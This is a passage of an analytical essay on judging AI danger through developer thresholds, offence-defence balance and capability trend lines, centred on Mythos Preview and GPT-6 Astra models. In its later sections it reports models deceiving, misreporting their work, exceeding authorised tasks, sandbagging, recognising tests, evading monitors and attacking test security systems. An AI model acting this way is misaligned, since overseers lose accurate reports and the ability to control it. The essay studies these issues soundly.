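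*AI safety is not a model property* (2024) argues for putting most defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't tell whether the user wants to sell a product or steal a password. If it refuses, it fails the honest marketer, and if it complies, it may help the thief. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the thief whether a person or a model wrote the email. Similarly, a defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find bugs in the same program. If developers made their models useless for this, defenders would lose a valuable tool, while determined attackers would train their own models.

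### Attackers do not wait for adoption

The argument from slow adoption does not cover criminals. A hospital may take years to adopt an AI tool, but a criminal can start using one as soon as it is available. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed that AI was changing the labour market slowly, but he thought it could quickly become dangerous in ways even its developers did not foresee, and that this justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies release. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that their argument about misuse rests on the offence-defence balance (whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability) and on society's capacity to improve that balance.

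Like Carlini and colleagues, they found the history of fuzzers encouraging. Fuzzers have been better than unaided humans at detecting flaws for years, and defenders, who have deeper access to the systems they test, have gained a great deal from them partly for that reason. The comparison works well for finding flaws but less well for exploiting them, because people using a fuzzer usually still have to write the exploit themselves, while Mythos Preview could often write it without them.

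Narayanan and Kapoor expected some disruption during the transition. They recalled that teenagers had once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and thought AI could upset the balance again, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They called Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because open models were only months behind the best closed ones.

They argued that if a restriction gains only a few months, governments should use the time to improve resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They wanted AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power companies, and rewards for security experts who report flaws in a wider range of systems. They also thought that testing models before release could help by giving defenders more time.

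Narayanan and Kapoor objected to long-term efforts to keep dangerous capabilities from the public. Nuclear non-proliferation was enormously costly, but governments could enforce it to some extent because the enriched uranium that bombs require is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They expected that a government determined to stop AI's spread would have to restrict open models and even paid access to capable closed ones, and would probably then extend its control to research. They also thought such a policy would be fragile because one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it.

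Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative works only if someone builds the defences. They admitted that governments' efforts so far had been underwhelming, and blamed this partly on the difficulty of coordinating the many bodies involved. If hospitals remain poorly protected when open models reach Mythos Preview's level, those models could be dangerous even by their account. If their argument is sound, a test score alone cannot establish danger, because the danger also depends on the defences. The score is still relevant, because a large gain in attacking ability can give attackers an advantage over defenders.

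Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their general view as the models have improved. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned readers that disappointment with GPT-5 was not a good reason to adopt that view. By the same logic, an impressive model is not enough to refute it. They also wrote in 2025 that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that AI was already writing most code. He argued that engineers had not become obsolete, because much of their work is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. He still expected the wider transformation to take decades.

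In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that one development, recursive self-improvement, could cause some abrupt changes even if most organisations adopted AI slowly. They doubted that AI could speed up AI research without limit, because the research also depends on computing power, money and real-world data. But they acknowledged that they might be wrong, and recommended early-warning systems for recursive self-improvement.

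## The case for judging by lines drawn in advance

Friedman and Marcus both formed their opinions of Claude Mythos Preview after Anthropic had announced it. People who hold the third position think this is too late to start deciding what counts as dangerous. They want a developer to write down, before a model exists, which abilities would enable serious harm and what it will do if a model has them. The developer would then test each new model for those abilities and act on the result.

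One reason to draw lines in advance is that people find it hard to judge a finished model impartially. Its developer has spent heavily on it and wants to sell it, and critics may have staked their reputations on the claim that it would be harmless or dangerous. A rule set before the model exists makes it harder for either side to change the standard to suit the result, as Yudkowsky thought people did after Deep Blue won at chess.

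Deciding early also gives a developer time to prepare. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, well before its models approached the abilities the framework covers. In June 2025, as the models neared the threshold for biology, OpenAI set out how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding its testing and working with outside experts.

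### How OpenAI writes a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path from the ability to harm, the harm must be severe, and testers must be able to measure the ability. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and people must be unable to cause it at the same scale and cost with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI found that three abilities met these conditions: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and improving AI itself.

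OpenAI's framework handles marginal risk in an unusual way, by comparing each model with a fixed 2021 baseline so that gains add up across releases. If OpenAI compared each model with the one before it, a long series of small gains could produce a very dangerous model without any single release appearing to add much.

For each ability, OpenAI writes a threat model, which is an account of how the ability could lead to severe harm, and uses it to set two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

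### GPT-6 Astra, from threat model to release

OpenAI followed all these steps when it assessed its model GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Its threat model for cyberattack was that a lone actor who could find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software might hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

OpenAI had based the Critical threshold on this, and a model can meet it in either of two ways. Without human help, it can find and write working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about. Or, given only a general goal, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

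OpenAI had placed its previous flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026), Sol could find flaws and write parts of an exploit, but in OpenAI's tests it could not complete an attack on its own. The security lab Irregular also found that Sol struggled with well-defended targets.

OpenAI evaluated Astra with automated benchmarks and expert-led tests. On ExploitBench, in which a model turns known vulnerabilities into exploits, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. These flaws had become public between June and August, after Astra's knowledge ended in April. Astra still took control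 of the program far more often than Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws.

The experts then gave Astra a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a browser attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. Critics had discounted Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits because Anthropic had removed the sandbox. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control.

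On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had. A score alone could not settle the question, because the threshold requires exploits in "many" critical systems and OpenAI's published examples came from browsers and one operating system. Someone had to judge that the skill would carry over to other systems. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

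OpenAI began the safeguards before it was sure. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The attack on Hugging Face was a large part of the reason for these pauses, so they cannot be attributed entirely to Astra's test results.

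OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first announcement. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals, although OpenAI had other filters in place. The company restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and judged the remaining risk low enough.

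OpenAI had much less to guide it in that last judgement than in the earlier ones. In its 2025 framework, it described in advance what a Critical model could do, but not which safeguards would be good enough. It promised only to halt further development until it had specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on that version, had pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter controls. It could argue that it did not have to halt development while it was still unsure about the threshold, but a critic could fairly reply that this was less than the framework had led people to expect.

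### Where other developers put their lines

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. They resemble OpenAI's, but they are not identical.

| Threshold | Who the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
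| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can run the whole process through laboratory equipment | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a regulated or new one without human intervention |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |

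OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 are nearly the same line. Critical and CB-2 differ more, because OpenAI's wording includes a model that needs no human help, and Anthropic's depends more on how much damage the weapon could do. Anthropic also compares what people can do with the model to what they could have done with the tools of 2023, while OpenAI's baseline is 2021.

The companies also attach different consequences to crossing a line. Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic had to decide whether each model required a particular AI Safety Level, or ASL, which came with a set of safeguards, so it asked whether each test result could "rule in" or "rule out" a threshold. Under version 3, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed its thresholds, but it puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. If the safeguards for a threshold are already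 in place, it may spend less time on whether the model has crossed it. This saves effort when the answer would change nothing in practice, but it gives outsiders a less definite answer to check.

Which abilities a developer sets thresholds for can matter even more than how it words them. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattack covers a model that automates the discovery and exploitation of significant flaws, which comes close to describing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's policy had no such threshold, so the same abilities triggered no obligation. Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation, an area OpenAI had removed from its own framework five months earlier.

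Standards for severity also differ between companies, and sometimes within one. Anthropic uses its narrow definition of "catastrophic" only for its voluntary policy. For legal compliance, it uses one that includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. An attack on a hospital network could therefore be catastrophic under the legal definition but not the voluntary one. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit laws in California and the European Union.

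### "Crossed" and "cannot rule out"

Tests usually place a model's ability within a range. If the whole range lies above a threshold, the developer can say that the model has crossed it, and if the whole range lies below, the developer can rule that out. If the threshold falls inside the range, the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed it.

Testers often cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. A success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure is only weak evidence that it lacks one, so a crossing is easier to prove than to rule out. A developer that waits for proof will often act late, while one that acts whenever it cannot rule out a crossing will sometimes restrict a harmless model.

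Most of the main declarations so far have been precautionary. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, with tighter security against theft and stronger measures against misuse for weapons. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice to cause severe harm. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyberattack, again as a precaution. But with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first said that it could not rule out the Critical threshold and then, after more tests, declared that the model had met it.

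A developer's precautionary declaration that a model has crossed a threshold is evidence that the developer's tests are no longer reassuring, which is a good reason for more care. It is weak evidence that the model could do what the threshold describes, so people who treat every such declaration as proof of a dangerous ability will overestimate the danger.

Anthropic's judgements on Mythos Preview show how uncertain these decisions can be. The company found it hard to be confident whether the model had reached CB-1, but used filters that block dangerous requests anyway. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Experts who tested the model found it very good at combining published research but poor at original work. It tended to design overcomplicated experiments and misjudge which plans were feasible. When biology PhDs tried to construct catastrophic scenarios with its help, none produced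 a plan free of critical flaws. Yet the model nearly matched leading experts in a test of designing biological sequences.

Anthropic also had to interpret its own threshold. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "significantly help" the relevant attackers. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview and many other models already did, because they made such people more productive in general. It rejected that reading because it wanted the threshold to mark a major change in what attackers could do, such as they might get from constant access to a world-leading expert. It planned to revise the wording accordingly.

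Two months later, Anthropic again decided that a model, Mythos 5, had not reached CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment". It believed that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is so close to the threshold's wording that the decision depended heavily on Anthropic's stricter interpretation. The interpretation is reasonable, since a threshold that almost every model crosses would be useless. But Anthropic explained it only after it had a model to judge, which drawing lines in advance is meant to prevent.

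Better tests would leave less room for interpretation, but models are outgrowing the existing ones. Mythos Preview reached the top of many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on noisy trends and its staff's subjective impressions.

OpenAI had similar trouble in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it classified as High in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described "mixed changes" from earlier models and no distinct leap in biological ability. Another outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while two leading experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspected that the model had detected it was being tested and was in effect sandbagging, or performing below its real ability, whether or not by choice. In such cases, OpenAI's framework requires a better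 testing method or a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. But testers still have to notice the sandbagging and decide how high to set the bound.

These tests can be useful even when they do not show which side of a line a model is on. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests about evading screening of biological orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

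### Developers can rewrite their own lines

A threshold in a voluntary policy binds a developer only until the developer changes the policy, as OpenAI did in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company reduced its levels to High and Critical and removed persuasion, saying it would handle that risk through rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Under the first version, a model reached Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on certain beliefs. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, did not think the other measures excused OpenAI from tracking such an ability. The forum post on the same revision concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

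In August 2026, just as Astra approached the top of the scale, OpenAI began another revision of its safety rules, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that rewrites its rules when a valuable product is about to break them has a conflict of interest.

OpenAI nevertheless handled Astra better than the objection would suggest. When it declared Astra Critical, it used the threshold it had published sixteen months earlier, almost word for word. It could have avoided the declaration by interpreting "many" systems as more than it had tested, but it did not. The August changes to its practice also added requirements, such as broader monitoring and stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. A developer that could never revise its framework could not correct its mistakes, including thresholds that were too lax.

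The objection is strongest when a developer loosens a rule or reinterprets it in its own favour, and outsiders may struggle to tell either change from an honest correction. Anthropic's planned change to CB-2 could be described as a clarification or a retreat. A developer could reduce suspicion by publishing the old and new wording together and judging any model already in testing by the old wording. It could also let people outside the company make the judgement, or at least let them publish their disagreement.

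### Some danger lies in how a model behaves

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, whether someone directs it or it acts on its own. It does not cover how likely the model is to misbehave, which can vary greatly among models with the same abilities.

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved a planned October release for this reason. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the new model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task the user had authorised without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

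Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* described a trade-off behind the problem. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up before finishing a task, but it was also more likely to continue when it should have stopped, sometimes using outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to find the right balance.

A threshold for hacking ability could not have distinguished GPT-6.1 Astra from GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI had already released the older model with a rating of Critical, the highest level. Mowshowitz noted the same problem with GPT-6.2 Astra, which seemed to him moderately better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra but which OpenAI also rated Critical.

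OpenAI's framework also covered behaviour, listing sandbagging and undermining safeguards as "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not track as closely as cyberattack. If a model reaches High in any tracked ability, OpenAI must also prepare a report on its safeguards against misalignment. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI wanted this documentation eventually to become a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before it reaches the public.

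Developers can therefore also set standards for behaviour in advance. For example, testers could limit the share of trials in which a model may break a rule. OpenAI already runs a suitable test, based on the Hugging Face attack, which gives a model very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56% of trials, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

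A good result may be weak evidence of how a model behaves outside the test. A model can behave well because it recognises a test, whereas it cannot write a working exploit by accident. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating intentions in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. GPT-6 Astra could also evade the monitors in some tests when researchers instructed it to. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitoring in some of them. It was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to, but milder than, one that had helped to keep GPT-6.1 Astra from being released. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway. Without a published standard for such faults, outsiders cannot tell whether it was enough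 of an improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra to justify the different decision.

### Lists can miss abilities nobody expected

OpenAI will track an ability only if someone can already measure it and trace a path from it to severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but they exclude dangers that nobody has thought of. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) made this objection in *AI #197*, warning that AI would "gain new capabilities in ways you were not considering in advance". His example was that week's news about cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep messages, payments and stored files secret.

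On 2 December, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, they said American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not name the systems. They concluded that the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat, but wanted faster upgrades because they expected such abilities to spread, including to criminals and hostile states.

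The NSA sounded more urgent in its announcement the same day. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the agency called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information. It told the operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The two statements are compatible because upgrades take a long time, and the NSA said adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

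Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the call in a joint statement, which Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) described as rare. The companies promised to help organisations and governments make the change. Anthropic had published a method that Monday that quantum computers could use against post-quantum encryption, but a US official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery. The newspaper's report, which appeared in the *Hindustan Times* as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, added that the significance of the discoveries was unclear. The official would not say which companies had made the discoveries.

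This only modestly supports Mowshowitz's objection. The public statements do not establish that an AI model broke a widely used cipher, or that one made the discoveries without human help. The existing lists also did not omit cryptography entirely. OpenAI's cyber category is broad enough to include it, although the thresholds concern exploits and attacks on hardened targets, and a mathematical weakness in a cipher fits that wording poorly. The companies also told the government what they had found, so people can act even when a list has a gap.

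Mythos Preview is a clearer example of an incomplete list, because Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, the ability that worried the company most. Other developers had anticipated this risk, so Anthropic could have added a threshold for it, but a list can't cover a danger that everyone has missed.

A developer can partly protect itself by also examining any model that is much more capable than the last, even if it crosses no listed threshold. Anthropic's policy has a limited rule of this kind, which applies when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its latest risk report. The company must then publish a discussion of how the new abilities and behaviour change its analysis. Such a rule can prompt a search for unlisted dangers, but only if the developer can tell an unusually large gain from an ordinary one.

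## How far a model is ahead of the trend

Anyone who calls a new model a capability jump needs a trend line and a measure of how far above it the model scored. Analysts usually state that distance in months:

months ahead = (model's score − trend line's value on the model's date) / (points the line rises per month)

Anthropic published the figures for this calculation in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which it announced nine days after Mythos Preview. It fitted a line to the scores of eight earlier models on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The line rose 13.6 points a year, or about 1.13 a month. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, so it was 5.8 / 1.13 ≈ 5 months ahead of trend. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the line, which put it less than a month ahead and was within the margin of error.

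Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as further evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was larger, in which case Anthropic's underlying pace had not changed. The two models came out too close together for Opus 4.7 to be evidence of whether Mythos Preview later sped up Anthropic's research. In June, Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5, was still "on the expected trendline" in its ability to do AI research. But in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's own index, above what the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted.

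### The choice of line

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic also tried to measure whether its progress had sped up. It fitted one line to the scores of models before a chosen breakpoint and another to the scores of those after it, then divided the second slope by the first. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint one model later, at Opus 4.6, the same scores gave a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28.

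The second figure is so large because only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so a single score determines the slope of the later line. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score two months later, that line would have been about half as steep. Anthropic acknowledged that it had few data points and that the size of the bend varied a lot when it changed the benchmarks or the method. It was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include. A claim that Anthropic's progress had quadrupled would therefore have depended mostly on where someone chose to break the line.

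The months-ahead figure does not need a breakpoint, but it still depends on which models are in the trend. Anthropic's line contains only Anthropic's models. *How good is Mythos?* (May 2026), a post in the newsletter Point Estimate, objected that a real acceleration would have to show up against other developers' models too. For instance, Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on a mathematics competition for American high-school students, far higher than Anthropic's earlier models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 95%. Mowshowitz thought it was correct to compare Claude models with one another. Anthropic's own line better shows whether Anthropic has sped up, while a line through the best models from every developer shows whether anyone can now do something that nobody could do before.

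Mythos's lead is smaller when measured against the trend for all developers' models. *How good is Mythos?* used the benchmark results Anthropic had released to estimate the model's score on Epoch's public index at 160.35, about one month ahead of trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a flawed coding benchmark with a better one and adding a few others raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead. A third method, converting Anthropic's AECI score directly to Epoch's scale, gave a lead of 1.6 months.

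A lead of a few months is hard to distinguish from none. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At Epoch's recent rate of 16.6 points a year, that interval spans about five months of progress. The size of a lead also depends on which years the trend line covers. Epoch AI found that its index had risen faster since developers began building reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. A single line fitted to the whole history, including the slower years, would put nearly every recent model ahead of trend. The newer, steeper line already includes the speed-up, so a model can be on that trend even though progress is faster than it used to be.

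### Three weeks or seven months ahead at hacking

Estimates of the lead in hacking differ much more. *How good is Mythos?* fitted a separate trend to the best earlier scores on each public cyber benchmark and found that Mythos Preview's median lead across the benchmarks was about three weeks. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had since released to the public, was slightly further ahead. In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, more than twice GPT-5.5's lead.

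| Estimate | Model | Ability | Months ahead | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How good is Mythos?* | Mythos Preview | Hacking | 0.75 | 2.6 at the 90th percentile |
| *How good is Mythos?* | GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 1.36 | 4.8 at the 90th percentile |
| Epoch AI | Mythos Preview | Hacking, mostly exploits | 7 | 3 to 13 (90% interval) |
| Epoch AI | GPT-5.5 | Hacking, mostly exploits | 3 | 1 to 5 (90% interval) |
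| *How good is Mythos?* | Mythos Preview | General, Epoch's benchmarks | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| *How good is Mythos?* | Mythos Preview | General, adjusted benchmarks | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |

The two estimates for GPT-5.5 are compatible. Those for Mythos Preview hardly overlap, so statistical noise probably does not explain the difference.

One reason is that testers used different versions of the model. Some of the early results came from an unfinished internal version, which Epoch AI agreed was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. Microsoft, for example, tested that version on writing rules to detect attacks, and the model scored almost exactly on trend. The version Anthropic gave to the Glasswing partners was much stronger. People who said in May that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview were reading the published scores correctly, but many of those scores came from a weaker version than the one Anthropic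 had announced.

Saturation may also have hidden part of the gain. *How good is Mythos?* describes CyberGym as a good benchmark with room left at the top. It treats the benchmark as the best evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, exactly on trend, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI thought that faulty tasks had left CyberGym essentially saturated. If no model could fairly score above 85%, for example, the rise from Opus 4.6's 74% to Mythos Preview's 83.1% would represent more than three times as much added ability on a logistic curve as it would with a ceiling of 100%. Nobody has established the ceiling, so the CyberGym score cannot rule out a large jump.

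By June, harder tests were available. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and awards up to 16 points for each, depending on how much control the model gains over the program. ExploitGym has 898 flaws in browsers, the Linux operating system and other programs, and counts an attempt only if the model runs code of its choice. Much of the lead that Epoch AI found came from these two benchmarks, along with AISI's cyber ranges and a set of 405 flawed financial programs on the Ethereum blockchain. These tests mainly measure exploit development, so the seven-month lead does not describe hacking as a whole.

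Epoch AI also had to combine results that were scored by different rules. Most of its benchmarks give the model one attempt at each task, but OpenAI counts one of its simulated networks as solved if the model succeeds in any of 16 attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten would score 10% by the first rule and, if the attempts are independent, about 81% by the second. The index can partly correct for this by treating tests with the more lenient rule as easier. But comparisons between models become unreliable if a developer changes its rule from one model to the next.

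No unsaturated public benchmark measures the ability to find flaws, so it has no trend line. Epoch AI looked instead at how many high and critical flaws 21 large organisations had published. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. A better model could explain the increase, but so could the money and staff time that Project Glasswing brought to the search. In curl, a widely used data-transfer program that AI tools had already searched heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview was mainly better at judging their severity and avoiding false alarms.

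### Memorised answers, dates and prices

Memorisation would make a model look further ahead than it is, and in this case it mainly affects the estimates of general ability. *How good is Mythos?* found that Mythos Preview's largest lead on any benchmark was ten months, on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI had examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found that 82 of them (59.4%) were so badly specified or tested that even a very capable programmer might fail them. If a model cannot fairly solve any of the 82, the highest fair score is 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty tasks.

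The model may have guessed some of the details that the faulty tests required, but its score is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that memorisation was not the main reason for the improvement. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark meant to be harder to memorise, the model was about three months ahead of the trend. Yet Anthropic's detector gave a typical solution on that benchmark a 42% chance of being memorised, compared with 35% on the older one. Either the newer benchmark had also leaked into the training data or the detector was unreliable. Without SWE-bench Pro, the higher of the two estimates on Epoch's scale would fall by 0.9 points, or less than a month of progress.

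A model's lead also depends on how it is dated, and shrinks by a month for every month later the date is set. *How good is Mythos?* dated other models from their public release but Mythos Preview from its announcement in April. The public first got a model of this class in June. Dating Mythos Preview from then would erase its lead in general ability and cut its lead in hacking, which Epoch AI put at seven months, to five. The announcement date is better for judging how fast developers are progressing, since the model already existed in April, but the public release date is more relevant to what a criminal could use.

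Accounting for price can reverse how two models rank. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested barely beat GPT-5.5 with the same number of tokens, but GPT-5.5 cost a fourth or a fifth as much per token. For the same money, GPT-5.5 would probably have done better than that version.

For exploit development, Epoch AI's estimate is more convincing because it used the version partners received and tests that could still separate the best models. The lead was probably real, although it may have been as short as three months. For general ability, a lead of one or two months over the whole industry fits the evidence better than Anthropic's estimate of five. Mythos Preview was therefore a jump in one dangerous skill but not clearly a jump in general ability, so someone who looks only at a general index would miss it.

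### How smooth progress can look sudden

A model can also seem to jump in ability because of how testers score it. If a task has 32 equally hard, independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the whole task about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the task 19% of the time, and at 98% it does so 52% of the time. A tester who records only completed tasks sees a large jump, even though the model improved modestly on each step.

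AISI's 32-step range, "The Last Ones", shows something similar. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and Opus 4.6 never did, but as *How good is Mythos?* pointed out, Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt. If every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, the average number of steps a model completes is

p(1 − p^32) / (1 − p),

where p is its chance of success at each step. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, which implies that p was about 95.3%. Mythos Preview completed 22, which implies about 97.6%. On these assumptions, a gain of little more than two percentage points per step would have doubled the expected completion rate, from about 22% to 46%.

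Both models finished less often than this, perhaps because the last steps were harder. Luck may also have played a part. If both models were equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would get all three of the successes in their twenty attempts about one time in ten. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of its 10 attempts, which is not a statistically significant difference from Mythos Preview's 3. The stronger version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10. By the simple formula, p would have to rise from 96.3% to 98.4% for the completion rate to go from 30% to 60%.

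Scoring only completed attacks is still reasonable, because an attacker who fails at step 28 does not control the network, though the range leaves out the defenders that a real attacker would face. The average number of steps completed is more useful for forecasting. It was rising before any model finished, so people could have used it to predict that one soon would.

Researchers had argued about the same effect in language models a few years earlier. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On arithmetic and several other tasks, models had scored near chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) replied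 that the sharpness often came from the scoring. If a model has to get every digit of a sum right, its chances of success multiply across the digits, as an attacker's do across 32 steps. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. Wei and colleagues had also warned that strict scoring might disguise gradual gains.

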